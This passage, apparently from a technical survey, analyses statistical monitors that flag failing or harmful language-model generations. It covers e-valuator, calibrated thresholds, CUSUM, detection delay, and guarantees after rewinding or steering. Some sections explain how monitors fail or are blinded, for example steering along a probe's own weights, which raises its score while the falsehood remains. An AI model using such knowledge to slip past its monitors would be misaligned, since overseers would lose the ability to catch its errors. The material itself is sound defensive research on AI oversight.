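|---|---|---|
| MATH | Little difference between the calibrated monitors | Plain threshold |
| FineHarm | Plain threshold | Plain threshold |
| Red-teaming conversations | E-valuator, calibrated | Plain threshold |

Only the version with Ville's threshold exceeded the false-alarm limit. On Mistral's solutions, it did so at α = 5% and 10%, the settings an operator is most likely to want. It also had the highest power at strict settings, but a monitor can always catch more by raising more false alarms. The two papers agree that 1/α is not a safe threshold for an estimated ratio.

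On MATH, the calibrated e-valuator had about the same power as a plain threshold set with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. A threshold set with conformal risk control caught somewhat more incorrect solutions, as expected, because that method limits the false-alarm rate only on average. The plain thresholds flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through, and the e-valuators flagged them much later.

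Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the plain threshold on unsafe runs to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. They present this as something e-valuator can't do. Ville's threshold can't, but an operator could calibrate a threshold on the estimated ratio in the same way, using the highest ratio in each failed run. Calibrating either threshold this way leaves false alarms uncapped, and in the experiments a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate.

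### The quality of the signal

The choice of signal had a much larger effect than the choice of test. For Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with the log-probability of the least likely token in each step, which takes almost no extra compute. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the incorrect solutions with the reward model and about half with the log-probabilities. Flagging 30% of runs at random would catch about 30% of the incorrect solutions, so the log-probabilities carry some information, but none of the four monitors using them came close to the results with the reward model.

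The harmful-text results fit the same pattern. Power was close to 1 on FineHarm, where the verifier had trained on the dataset's own token labels. It stayed below 0.8 when Llama Guard judged unfinished red-teaming conversations, which it had not been trained to do.

A better signal can come from a simple program instead of a larger model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses such programs to check an agent's work, for example by recomputing a total from the figures the agent's tools returned. On 120 new episodes, the check on totals caught 54% of failures and flagged none of 64 successful runs. On an earlier set, a statistical monitor that accumulated evidence from the agent's behaviour also caught 54% of failures, but flagged 17% of the successful runs.

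The strength of the verifiers also explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. When every monitor catches over 90% of failures, accumulation can add at most a few points. The verifiers in the e-valuator experiments left far more room for improvement. Ties may also have affected the plain threshold less in the MATH comparison by Schirmer and colleagues, because their reward model gives a continuous probability rather than a written one.

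### Why the papers disagree about speed

Each paper reports that its preferred monitor is faster, but the two measure speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average each monitor's alarm time over the failed runs it caught, so the averages cover different sets of runs.

Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 failed runs, each 40% of the way through. Monitor B catches the same 50 runs at the same points, and another 30 runs at the 90% mark. B's average alarm time is (50 × 40% + 30 × 90%)/80 = 59%, compared with 40% for A. B looks much slower by this measure, although it never raises an alarm later than A does. If a missed run counts as an alarm at 100%, A averages 70% and B averages 67%.

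*E-valuator* reports the average run length of failed runs. If that average counts missed runs at their full length, as the term usually implies, a monitor can improve it by catching more runs as well as by catching them early. The same pair of monitors could then produce both papers' findings. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by reading alarm times together with the detection rate. They also exclude monitors that catch fewer than 90% of failures from the timing comparison.

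This can't be the whole explanation, because on FineHarm the plain thresholds caught the largest number of harmful responses and still flagged them earliest. There the verifier scores all the text so far at every token, so a low score already reflects the earlier tokens and the previous scores add little. The number of steps may also hurt e-valuator. If every token is a step, the classifier for token 200 takes 200 scores as input but has only a limited number of labelled runs for training.

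### When accumulation helps

Accumulating evidence should help most when each score gives only weak evidence of trouble but the trouble persists. Suppose a text has 50 steps and each gives an independent risk score, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above its healthy average. One monitor raises an alarm if any score exceeds 3.08, which happens in 5% of healthy texts. The other bets that every score has risen by half a standard deviation. It multiplies its wealth by e^(0.5x − 0.125) after each score x and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

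| Text | Alarms from the threshold | Alarms from the accumulated bet |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 3% |
| In trouble, all scores 0.5 higher on average | 22% | 89% |
| Healthy, but all scores 0.25 higher on average | 11% | 35% |

In the troubled text, no single score stands out, but fifty slightly high scores together are strong evidence.

The result reverses if the problem shows in only one token, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise careful answer. If one step's score is 5 standard deviations higher on average and the rest are healthy, the threshold raises an alarm 97% of the time. A score of 5 multiplies the accumulated bet's wealth by only 11, which isn't enough to raise it from 1 at the start to the 20 needed for an alarm. The healthy steps before it will usually have reduced the wealth below 1 as well.

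A sequential test could instead bet on a single extreme score at an unknown step. With Ville's threshold, this bet would catch 87% of texts with one such score. But the bet's wealth depends almost entirely on the highest score so far, so with a calibrated threshold it behaves almost the same as the plain threshold. The two methods are also equivalent when the verifier's score is the exact value, because M_t then depends only on the latest score.

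Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much a monitor's speed depends on accumulating a score over time and how much on using a better score. The test used 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained hallucinations marked by human annotators. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the alarm from a linear score came an average of 30.8 tokens after the hallucination began. A nonlinear score, also computed separately for each token, reduced the delay to 17.9 tokens, and accumulating that score reduced it to 13.4. With a recurrent network, whose score already depends on all the earlier tokens, the delay was 13.4 tokens without further accumulation and 11.5 with it.

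Accumulating scores therefore saved 4.5 tokens when the scores had no memory and about 2 when they did, while switching from the linear to the nonlinear score saved 13. These averages again cover only the cases each detector caught, and the detectors with reported rates caught 24% to 40% of cases. The false-alarm limit was also so loose that it allowed more than one false alarm per clean text, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens.

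How long a fault lasts also matters. Dubey inserted faults into 1,002 agent episodes and compared a monitor that accumulates surprising behaviour across steps with one that judges each step separately. Both had thresholds calibrated on healthy episodes.

| Steps left after the fault | Extra share of failures caught by the accumulating monitor |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
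| 9 or more | 40 points |

Accumulation doesn't account for all of this gap, because the accumulating monitor also predicts each step from the earlier ones. The trend still matches the theory, and it limits the benefit in practice. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error, and neither monitor caught any of those. Of the 7% that lasted nine steps or more, the accumulating monitor caught 51% and the other monitor caught 17%.

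### The cost of sensitivity

A monitor that detects small, persistent changes will also detect harmless ones. In the last row of the table of simulated texts, every text is healthy, but scores have risen by a quarter of a standard deviation since calibration, perhaps because users now ask about a different subject. The threshold's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 11%, while the accumulated bet's rises from 3% to 35% because the small error affects its wealth at every step.

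Dubey saw a severe failure of this kind when an accumulating monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B flagged 75% of healthy episodes from Llama-3.1-8B, although the tasks and tools matched. The monitor ranked episodes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, and recalibrating it on the new model raised this to 0.89. The experiment does not show that a plain threshold would have transferred better, but the arithmetic suggests that an operator should recheck an accumulating monitor more often than a plain threshold.

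### Which monitor to use

A calibrated threshold is a better default than a sequential test for a monitor that reads text token by token. With a good verifier, it catches about as many failures, seems to catch them at least as early, and needs about half as many labels. It is also easier to fix when the traffic changes, because the operator resets one number instead of retraining classifiers.

E-valuator is worth trying when the verifier is weak, runs have perhaps five to thirty steps, failures tend to persist, and the operator has several hundred labelled runs. The HotpotQA results suggest that the gain can be large in these conditions. An operator who has the money to replace a weak verifier should probably do so first, because the quality of the signal mattered much more than the choice of test.

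An operator with enough data can check whether a sequential test or a calibrated threshold works better on their own system. They can use one set of labelled runs to build both monitors and compare their power at the same measured false-alarm rate. If they also compare speed, they should include every missed run. They should then set the chosen monitor's threshold on runs not used in the comparison.

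## How soon after a generation goes wrong can the alarm come?

Detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between the point where a generation goes wrong and the alarm. With the plain e-process, the delay grows with the length of the healthy text before that point, because the e-process loses value during healthy text and has to regain it before it can reach the alarm threshold.

In the flagged-chunk example, each healthy chunk lowers the log of the wealth by 0.2 nats on average, so 50 healthy chunks lower it by about 10 nats. Once the text goes wrong, the log of the wealth has to regain those 10 nats and then rise another 4.6 to take the wealth from 1 to the alarm threshold of 100. At 0.324 nats per chunk, this takes about 45 chunks, or 2,250 tokens, compared with 14 chunks for a text that is bad from the start. The false-alarm limit still holds, but many bad texts will end before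 the alarm.

### A separate bet for each start time

The gambler can avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial unit into 200 equal shares and betting the first from chunk 1, the second from chunk 2, and so on. Each share keeps its value until the gambler starts betting it, so the total is an average of e-processes with different start times. That average is also an e-process, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms to 1%.

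If trouble begins at chunk 51, the share that starts there has lost nothing, but it is only 1/200 of a unit. It has to grow by a factor of 20,000 to reach 100, which takes an extra ln 200 = 5.3 nats and brings the wait to about 31 chunks. The actual wait is a few chunks shorter because the shares that started just before or after also hold some wealth. The plain e-process detects trouble sooner if it starts within about the first 26 chunks.

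Equal shares require a maximum length. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, instead gives the bet that starts at step t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they sum to 1 however long the sequence continues. Farran's monitor checks whether a forecasting model's probabilities still match what happens, but the method works with any valid bet. The program doesn't have to store a separate bet for each start, because the total wealth follows

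M_t = e_t · (M_{t−1} + w_t),

where e_t is the factor at step t and w_t is the share that starts there. The drawback is that late starts get very small shares. The share for chunk 51 is 1/2,652, which costs 7.9 nats.

The table gives the estimated number of chunks between a generation going wrong and the alarm. These estimates ignore overshoot and help from neighbouring shares. The last row is for CUSUM, which has no such limit on false alarms.

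| Method, threshold 100 | Trouble from the start | After 10 healthy chunks | After 50 | After 150 | False alarms in 200 healthy chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain e-process | 14 | 20 | 45 | 107 | At most 1% |
| 200 equal shares | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | At most 1% |
| Shares of 1/(t(t + 1)) | 16 | 29 | 39 | 45 | At most 1% |
| CUSUM | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | About 18% |

### CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

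Suppose that a new gambler arrives at every chunk with a full unit of money, so that nobody has to divide a stake. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R is the total wealth of all the gamblers who have arrived, and the CUSUM statistic C is the wealth of the richest one. If L_n is the factor for chunk n, both need only one stored number:

R_n = (R_{n−1} + 1) · L_n

C_n = max(C_{n−1}, 1) · L_n

The logarithm of C is essentially the floored statistic in Ettifouri and colleagues' decoder. Trouble that starts late no longer takes longer to detect, because a gambler with a full unit starts betting just as the trouble begins. In the flagged-chunk example, CUSUM with a threshold of 100 takes at most 14 chunks on average to detect the trouble, wherever it starts.

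As in that decoder, Ville's guarantee no longer holds because of the added money, but a weaker bound still does. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-detector as a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null, at any stopping time, is at most the expected number of checks so far. Shiryaev–Roberts qualifies because n gamblers bring in n units by check n, and bets that are fair or worse can't increase that total on average. CUSUM also qualifies because the richest gambler never has more than all of them together.

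If the alarm sounds when an e-detector reaches b, its value at that moment is at least b. The average run length, which is the expected number of checks before a false alarm when nothing is wrong, is therefore also at least b. The scores may be dependent, because the condition on each factor is the same as for Ville's inequality.

The true run length can be much longer than b. With a threshold of 100 in the flagged-chunk example, the run length is roughly 180 chunks for Shiryaev–Roberts and 1,000 for CUSUM. An operator who knows the healthy flag rate can calculate the true run length and lower the threshold. For an operator who doesn't know the rate, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM and has the same guaranteed run length.

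### What a run length means for one generation

A run-length guarantee constrains only the average number of checks until a false alarm, so it can still allow many early false alarms. For example, a rule that interrupts 90% of healthy texts at the first check and the other 10% at check 1,000 has an average run length of 0.9 + 100 = 100.9 checks, which meets a target of 100.

Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold b raises a false alarm by check t with probability at most t/b. With a threshold of 100 and one check per chunk, at most 40% of healthy 40-chunk texts trigger an alarm. An e-process with the same threshold limits this to 1%.

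Operators can often estimate the probability more closely. Pollak and Tartakovsky show in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts when the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm within t checks is then about

1 − e^(−t / average run length).

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this formula to blood tests after heart attacks. With an average run length of 180 measurements, a patient whose potassium level never changes still has a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements. For texts that the monitor checks at every token, the formula gives:

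| Average run length | 40 tokens | 120 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 70% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 11% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5% |

An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over 200 chunks can use Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 20,000, since 200/20,000 = 1%. This is almost the same as the test with 200 equal shares, because dividing the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by 200 gives the wealth of the shares that have started, and dividing the threshold by 200 gives 100. The shorter wait in the CUSUM row of the earlier table therefore comes mostly from accepting more false alarms.

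Knowing the healthy flag rate exactly helps. A CUSUM threshold of about 2,000 would give a run length of about 20,000 chunks, which means a false-alarm rate near 1% over 200 chunks. The average delay would be at most about 23 chunks. But this threshold relies on a model of healthy text, which would be wrong if medical passages produced runs of flags.

Some increase in delay with text length is unavoidable if the probability of any false alarm over the whole text is capped. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) study detectors that cap this probability over T checks. They measure latency, a delay that the detector exceeds only with a small chosen probability, and prove that it must grow at least in proportion to log T for large T. Their own detectors achieve this growth rate without knowing T, by raising the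 CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts threshold as the data accumulate.

Run length is a more natural measure for a stream with no planned end. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes change-point alarms for deployed models, with one score per completed interaction. They could detect a change in refusals or hallucination rates after a model update. An occasional false alarm in this setting might only cause an unnecessary audit, whereas one during generation can spoil a user's answer.

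### A lower bound on the delay

The best possible delay depends on how much the monitor's observations differ between healthy and troubled text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference. It is the average, over observations in troubled text, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability in troubled text to its probability in healthy text. The divergence equals the growth rate of the best bet, which is 0.324 nats per chunk in the flagged-chunk example.

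Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as the required run length grows, no detector's worst-case average delay can be much below

log(average run length) / divergence.

Each observation supplies limited evidence on average, and a longer run length requires more evidence before an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that Lorden's delay assumes both the worst moment for the change and the worst possible data before it. Tze Leung Lai later proved the same bound for a milder measure that averages over the earlier data. CUSUM approaches the bound as the run length grows, and a slightly modified version is exactly optimal for Lorden's measure at every run length.

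At short run lengths, however, the delay can be shorter than the formula's minimum. In the flagged-chunk example, CUSUM with a threshold of 10 has an average run length of about 108 chunks. The formula gives a delay of 14 chunks, but the actual worst-case average delay is 7.3, counting the first troubled chunk. The difference arises because the formula omits a constant, which has a large effect at a run length of 100 but little effect at a billion.

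Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives a bound that holds at any run length γ. It requires independent observations and a false-alarm probability of at most t/γ by each check t. If D is the divergence and μ is the expected number of observations up to the alarm when trouble starts immediately, then

D·μ + μ ln μ − (μ − 1) ln(μ − 1) ≥ ln γ.

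For γ = 100 and D = 0.324, this gives a minimum of 5.9 chunks. CUSUM's 7.3 is fairly close to it.

### Hallucination onset on RAGTruth

In the RAGTruth study described earlier, Itkin also used Lorden's formula to estimate the shortest possible delay between the first token that annotators marked as hallucinated and the alarm. For every token, the detectors received 33 features, including the generator's log-probabilities and measures of whether the source material supports the text. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

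The table shows the average delay in tokens among the onsets that each detector caught, with the share it caught in brackets.

| Detector | One false alarm per 50 tokens | Per 100 tokens | Per 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
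| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Floor from the formula | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Most of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear score came from scoring each token better, not from accumulation. Itkin also trained the network on texts with their tokens in random order. With CUSUM and one false alarm per 100 tokens, this version took 15.6 tokens to raise the alarm instead of 11.5, so learning from token order saved only about four tokens.

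The average delay is much longer when it includes missed onsets. Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, which raised the average to between 56 and 66 tokens. According to the abstract, every detector caught under a third of onsets, but the nonlinear score caught 40%.

Itkin concludes that detecting onsets with few false alarms is hard. Part of the difficulty comes from allowing too many false alarms, because the evaluation counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. When false alarms became four times rarer, the share of onsets that the network with CUSUM caught rose from 19% to 32%. Raising a threshold can only delay an alarm, so the extra catches must come from texts where the detector had previously fired too early.

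A monitor that fired at random would also catch some onsets. If it fired on average once per 100 tokens, in 120-token texts with the onset halfway through, it would fire too early in 45% of texts and catch 25% of onsets, with an average delay of 27 tokens. The linear detector caught 31% with a delay of 31 tokens, so it may have done little better than chance. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught about as many as the random monitor would, but much sooner. This comparison is rough because real onsets fall at varying points in texts of varying length.

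### The assumptions behind the 1.3-token floor

The floor depends on the estimated divergence, and 3.5 nats probably overstates the usable evidence. Itkin obtained this figure by assuming that the features are independent and that each follows a bell curve. A CUSUM detector built on the same assumptions took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm, which suggests that they describe the features badly. An estimate without these assumptions gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, so the floor changes little.

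A larger problem is that the formula assumes every token provides independent evidence. Several features summarise a window of text or everything so far, so neighbouring tokens share much of their information. Itkin acknowledges that this makes the floor optimistic. Lai extended the bound to dependent data, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes, but the evidence per token then has to account for the dependence.

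The short run length also matters. For 3.5 nats and a run length of 100, the bound in Ramdas gives a minimum delay of 1.17 tokens, counting the first hallucinated token. Itkin counts an alarm on that token as zero delay, which makes the minimum about 0.2 tokens. In theory, an ideal detector could usually fire on the first hallucinated token if the features really supplied 3.5 nats of independent evidence.

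The theory also assumes that the generation stays wrong until the alarm. Hallucinated passages in RAGTruth last about 11 tokens on average, and under Itkin's model of their lengths, about two thirds end within 11 tokens. This hardly affects a minimum delay of one or two tokens, but it matters for a detector that takes 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm. Many of its alarms probably come after the passage has ended, and the evaluation still counts them as successful detections.

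Most of the gap between the floor and the measured delay comes from the learned score, which extracts only 0.78 nats per token. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the 11.5 that Itkin measured. Multiplying the score by a constant can't shorten the delay, because the threshold has to be multiplied by the same constant. Itkin also added features that measured how much the model's other answers to the same prompt contradicted each sentence. These supplied an estimated 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

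An operator who wants to interrupt at most 1% of faithful 120-token texts needs an average run length of about 12,000 tokens rather than 100. This raises the formula's minimum detection delay from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens. For the learned score, the delay given by the formula rises from 5.9 to 12 tokens, and 12 tokens is longer than the average hallucinated passage.

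## What is still guaranteed after the overseer has intervened?

The false-alarm limits described so far apply up to the first alarm, because every token until then comes from the unaltered model. Once the overseer rewinds, resamples or steers, the later tokens follow a different distribution, and the limits cover them only if the null hypothesis still holds. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor with this same scope, requiring the probability of a first alarm to be at most α under every process consistent with the null.

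### The ending nobody sees

Intervening also removes the evidence of whether the alarm was right. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each agent run by whether it needed intervention, based on how it ends without intervention. An operator can label past runs this way, but not a live run that the monitor has just halted.

Their monitor stops coding agents early. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, it saved 34% of the tokens with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. In deployment, nobody would have known that those 3 runs would have succeeded, because the monitor would have stopped them before they finished.

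A program can generate the same text twice, so with extra computation an overseer can recover the ending the text would have had without the intervention. The overseer can save the model's state at the alarm and let a hidden copy continue unaltered, provided the copy can't send emails or change files. Ettifouri and colleagues did something similar in the follow-up to their e-CUSUM decoder by giving the runs with and without the monitor the same random numbers. The 1,161 runs without an alarm matched their unmonitored versions token for token. In the other 339, the interventions corrected 53 wrong answers and spoiled 28 right ones. These were 7.8% of all the runs that would have failed without the monitor and 3.4% of those that would have succeeded.

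### Stop, restart or divide alpha

The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to allow one alarm per generation, after which the overseer halts the text or switches to a fixed fallback. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes such a design for robots. The design limits the probability of an alarm in each episode and triggers a predefined intervention when one occurs. Halting can itself be unsafe when a system acts in the world, yet most guardrails simply refuse to act after detecting a problem, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*.

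An overseer who wants to continue can start a new e-process with a wealth of 1 after every alarm. If the null still holds, given everything that has happened so far, each new test has at most an α chance of a false alarm. A second false alarm requires a first, so the probability of two or more is at most α², and of three or more α³. The expected number of false alarms in the generation is therefore at most

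α + α² + α³ + … = α/(1 − α),

which is 0.053 for α = 5%. This applies most clearly when the alarm only calls a human reviewer or a stronger verifier, two of the responses that Schirmer and colleagues suggest, because neither changes the text.

The calculation assumes that the text is healthy throughout. Suppose a text instead has five healthy stretches, separated by real problems that the monitor catches and the overseer repairs. Each stretch can raise a false alarm with probability up to 5%, so the probability of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

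Giving each new test a share of α, as Sequential-EDFL does for its segments, keeps the total probability of a false alarm within α. With α = 1% and shares of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the thresholds are 200, 400, 800 and so on. In the flagged-chunk example, each doubling of the threshold delays the alarm by about two chunks.

| After an alarm | Guarantee | Condition on the later text |
|---|---|---|
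| Halt, or switch the monitor off | At most an α chance of any false alarm | None |
| New test with a share of α | At most an α chance of any false alarm | The null holds in every healthy stretch |
| New test at full α | At most α/(1 − α) false alarms on average | The null holds to the end |

These restarts need a test that is valid given the past, such as a correct e-process. A threshold calibrated on whole generations doesn't qualify, because the good generations that trigger it are unusual. Suppose 5% of good texts are about medicine, and the monitor flags all of these and only these. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, but after a restart it will flag the same texts again. With three restarts, the average number of false alarms is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, nearly four times the 0.053 that the formula gives.

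### When rewinding preserves the null

In the flagged-chunk example, the null hypothesis is that the next chunk has at most a 5% chance of a flag, whatever came before. If the overseer deletes a chunk and the unaltered model writes a replacement, the replacement is a second draw from the same distribution. The bet is still fair, so the e-process remains valid.

The gambler also has to count the chunks that the overseer deletes. If the overseer deletes every flagged chunk and the gambler counts only the chunks that remain, the gambler's wealth can only fall and the monitor will never raise another alarm.

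Plain resampling may not repair much, though. In a test on 500 maths problems, Ettifouri and colleagues found that rewinding alone gave an accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 55.2% for no intervention. Their full method, which also lowered the temperature, penalised repetition and blocked suspect phrases, reached 56.2%. These results differ from no intervention by only five or six problems, so the evidence is weak. The three additions also change the next-token distribution, so the null hypothesis that held for the original model may not hold afterwards.

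### Steering with backtracking

Steering can also change the monitor's reading directly. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents FASB, a method that trains linear probes on a model's attention heads to recognise untruthful answers. After every token, it averages the readings of the best 24 heads. When the estimated probability of a deviation passes a threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with a steering vector added to the same heads, using stronger steering for larger deviations.

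The steering vector for each head consists of the probe's own weights, θ. If a probe reads the score θ·x from an activation x, then adding rθ to the activation gives

θ·(x + rθ) = θ·x + r|θ|².

The score improves by r|θ|² even if the model still writes the same falsehood. A monitor that reads the steered activations could therefore miss a second error. Strong steering can also make text incoherent or repetitive, and a monitor for repetition might then raise more alarms.

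Cheng and colleagues tested FASB with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| When the model is steered | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 66.5 |
| In every answer, at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| When the question alone looks risky | 72.6 |
| After an alarm, without deleting tokens | 62.1 |
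| After an alarm, with ten tokens deleted | 80.6 |

Steering after the alarm was worse than not steering unless the method also deleted the recent tokens. This is consistent with the long detection delays in Itkin's hallucination study, where the fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on average. If FASB had a similar delay, rewinding ten tokens would often leave the start of the error in place.

The share of truthful answers rose from 67% to 94%, but the share of informative ones fell from 99.5% to 86%. Cheng and colleagues tuned the threshold for performance, so FASB has no guaranteed limit on how many good answers it alters. Missed errors are a more likely explanation for the poor results at a threshold of 0.6 than the excessive intervention they suggest, because raising the threshold reduces intervention under their formula.

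### Recalibrating on altered text

To get a guarantee for a second alarm, an operator has to calibrate on text that the first intervention has altered. They would fix the first threshold and the steering rule, run both on past prompts, and keep the generations that triggered an alarm and still ended well. They would then set the second threshold using the worst score each of these generations reached after the intervention.

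For a 5% limit, the order-statistic rule needs 59 generations that triggered an alarm, were steered, and ended well. If 10% of all generations trigger an alarm and half of those end well once steered, collecting 59 takes about 1,180 labelled generations. A third alarm needs another calibration set, and changing the steering strength or rewind length makes the old data unreliable.

Calibrating the procedure as a whole and judging only the final text is less demanding. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this with a method first presented at NeurIPS 2025. The decoder pauses at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, and a guardrail model scores the text so far. If the score isn't safe enough, the decoder returns to the end of the previous claim and rewrites the next one. If it gets stuck, it perturbs the model's stored state, for example by adding noise, to produce more varied attempts.

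To obtain the guarantee, Kang and colleagues run the complete procedure, including rewinds, on calibration prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the risk. They therefore don't need to know how rewinding changes the text. The theorem is stated as a limit on the risk of each answer, but its proof limits only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set. In experiments with jailbreak prompts, the risk stayed below a 10% target in every tested setting. The abstract of the conference version of *C-SafeGen* also describes an online procedure that controls long-run risk as new queries arrive.

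This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A guardrail that rejects many harmless claims can still meet the target, perhaps more easily. The risk is also the guardrail's own estimate, so harmful text that it misses passes the filter and counts as safe.

Kang and colleagues also try to establish which distribution the rewound text follows. Their third theorem states that, without the added noise, the output has the model's original distribution restricted to texts that the guardrail accepts. It assumes that an unsafe claim makes the whole text unsafe and that at least one acceptable text exists. The result doesn't hold in general for the published algorithm, as a two-sentence answer shows:

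- The model opens with sentence A or sentence B, each with probability 50%, and the guardrail accepts both.
- The guardrail accepts 90% of the second sentences that follow A, but only 10% of those that follow B.
- Among the acceptable answers, 90% therefore open with A.
- The decoder rewrites only the rejected second sentence, so just 50% of its answers open with A.

The decoder would have to restart from the beginning after each rejection to produce the stated distribution. It instead keeps the opening, even one that usually leads to rejection, and searches for a continuation that passes.

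Other systems filter continuously instead of waiting for a single alarm. Value-filtered decoding replaces individual tokens. The sentence-level filter of Yu and colleagues holds text in a buffer and releases only the sentences that pass. A buffer makes rewinding more useful, because an overseer can't take back words the user has already read. But the false-alarm guarantee still covers only the text up to the first replacement.

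### The timing and success of an intervention

An accurate alarm is of little use if the intervention comes too late to change the outcome. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered models towards step-by-step reasoning by increasing internal features associated with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, increasing one feature at the first generated token raised accuracy on school maths problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, even though the prompt asked for an answer without explanation.

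When He and colleagues made the same change at a single later token, the effect fell sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared. It faded more gradually when they steered ten features at once. The decline was partly because the unsteered answers were very short, so a late change came when the model had nearly finished. The experiment also tested steering a model to start reasoning, not to repair a harmful answer. Still, the result is a reason for an overseer to rewind a long way before steering.

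Whether steering will work is partly predictable. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 target concepts such as using emojis or giving an explicit warning. They trained a classifier on the model's internal states during the first few tokens to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts it had not seen, the classifier had an F1 score of about 0.7, averaged over the three outcomes.

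The classifier correctly labelled 87–93% of the cases with excessive steering, but it also labelled 20–37% of the successes as steered too weakly. Only 11–23% of all attempts succeeded, but these included many with badly chosen strengths, so a tuned method should do better. An overseer could use such a classifier to abandon a failed attempt after a few tokens and try another strength. However, all the steering in this study began at the start of the response, and the classifier may be less accurate for interventions midway through a text.

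*RESCUE* (2026) shows how much the choice of intervention matters for robots. It tested failure monitors by the cost of acting on their alarms. In the two main conditions, both with a capable robot policy, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. When the thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data. Changing the intervention while keeping the same monitor improved the results of some alarms.

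### A monitor that kept setting itself off

The clearest example of feedback between a monitor and its own interventions comes from forecasting. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) studied three forecasting models whose weights stay fixed while a small adapter corrects their predictions as new data arrive. A monitor ranked each new error score among the previous 250 and bet that the scores were rising. Its null hypothesis was that the scores were exchangeable, and it raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, for a nominal α of 5%. Each alarm temporarily sped up the adapter's learning and partly reset its estimates, and the monitor's wealth then returned to 1.

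| Data | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| Artificial exchangeable scores | At most 1 of 60 |
| Five real data streams | 135 of 135 |
| Artificial data without drift, full system running | 60 of 60 |

If the real scores had been exchangeable, a valid monitor would have raised a false alarm in at most 7 or so of the 135 runs. The resets can't explain the excess, because they happen only after the first alarm, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that first alarm. The artificial scores show that the monitor itself was sound enough, so the excess had to come from the real scores.

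The alarms also made some forecasts worse. During a disturbance in the weather data, the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the adapter in its fast-learning state. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the error grew large enough to end the run. Further tests traced these failures to the partial reset and not to the faster learning. The failures occurred when the adapter received the true values immediately, but not when those values arrived 96 steps late.

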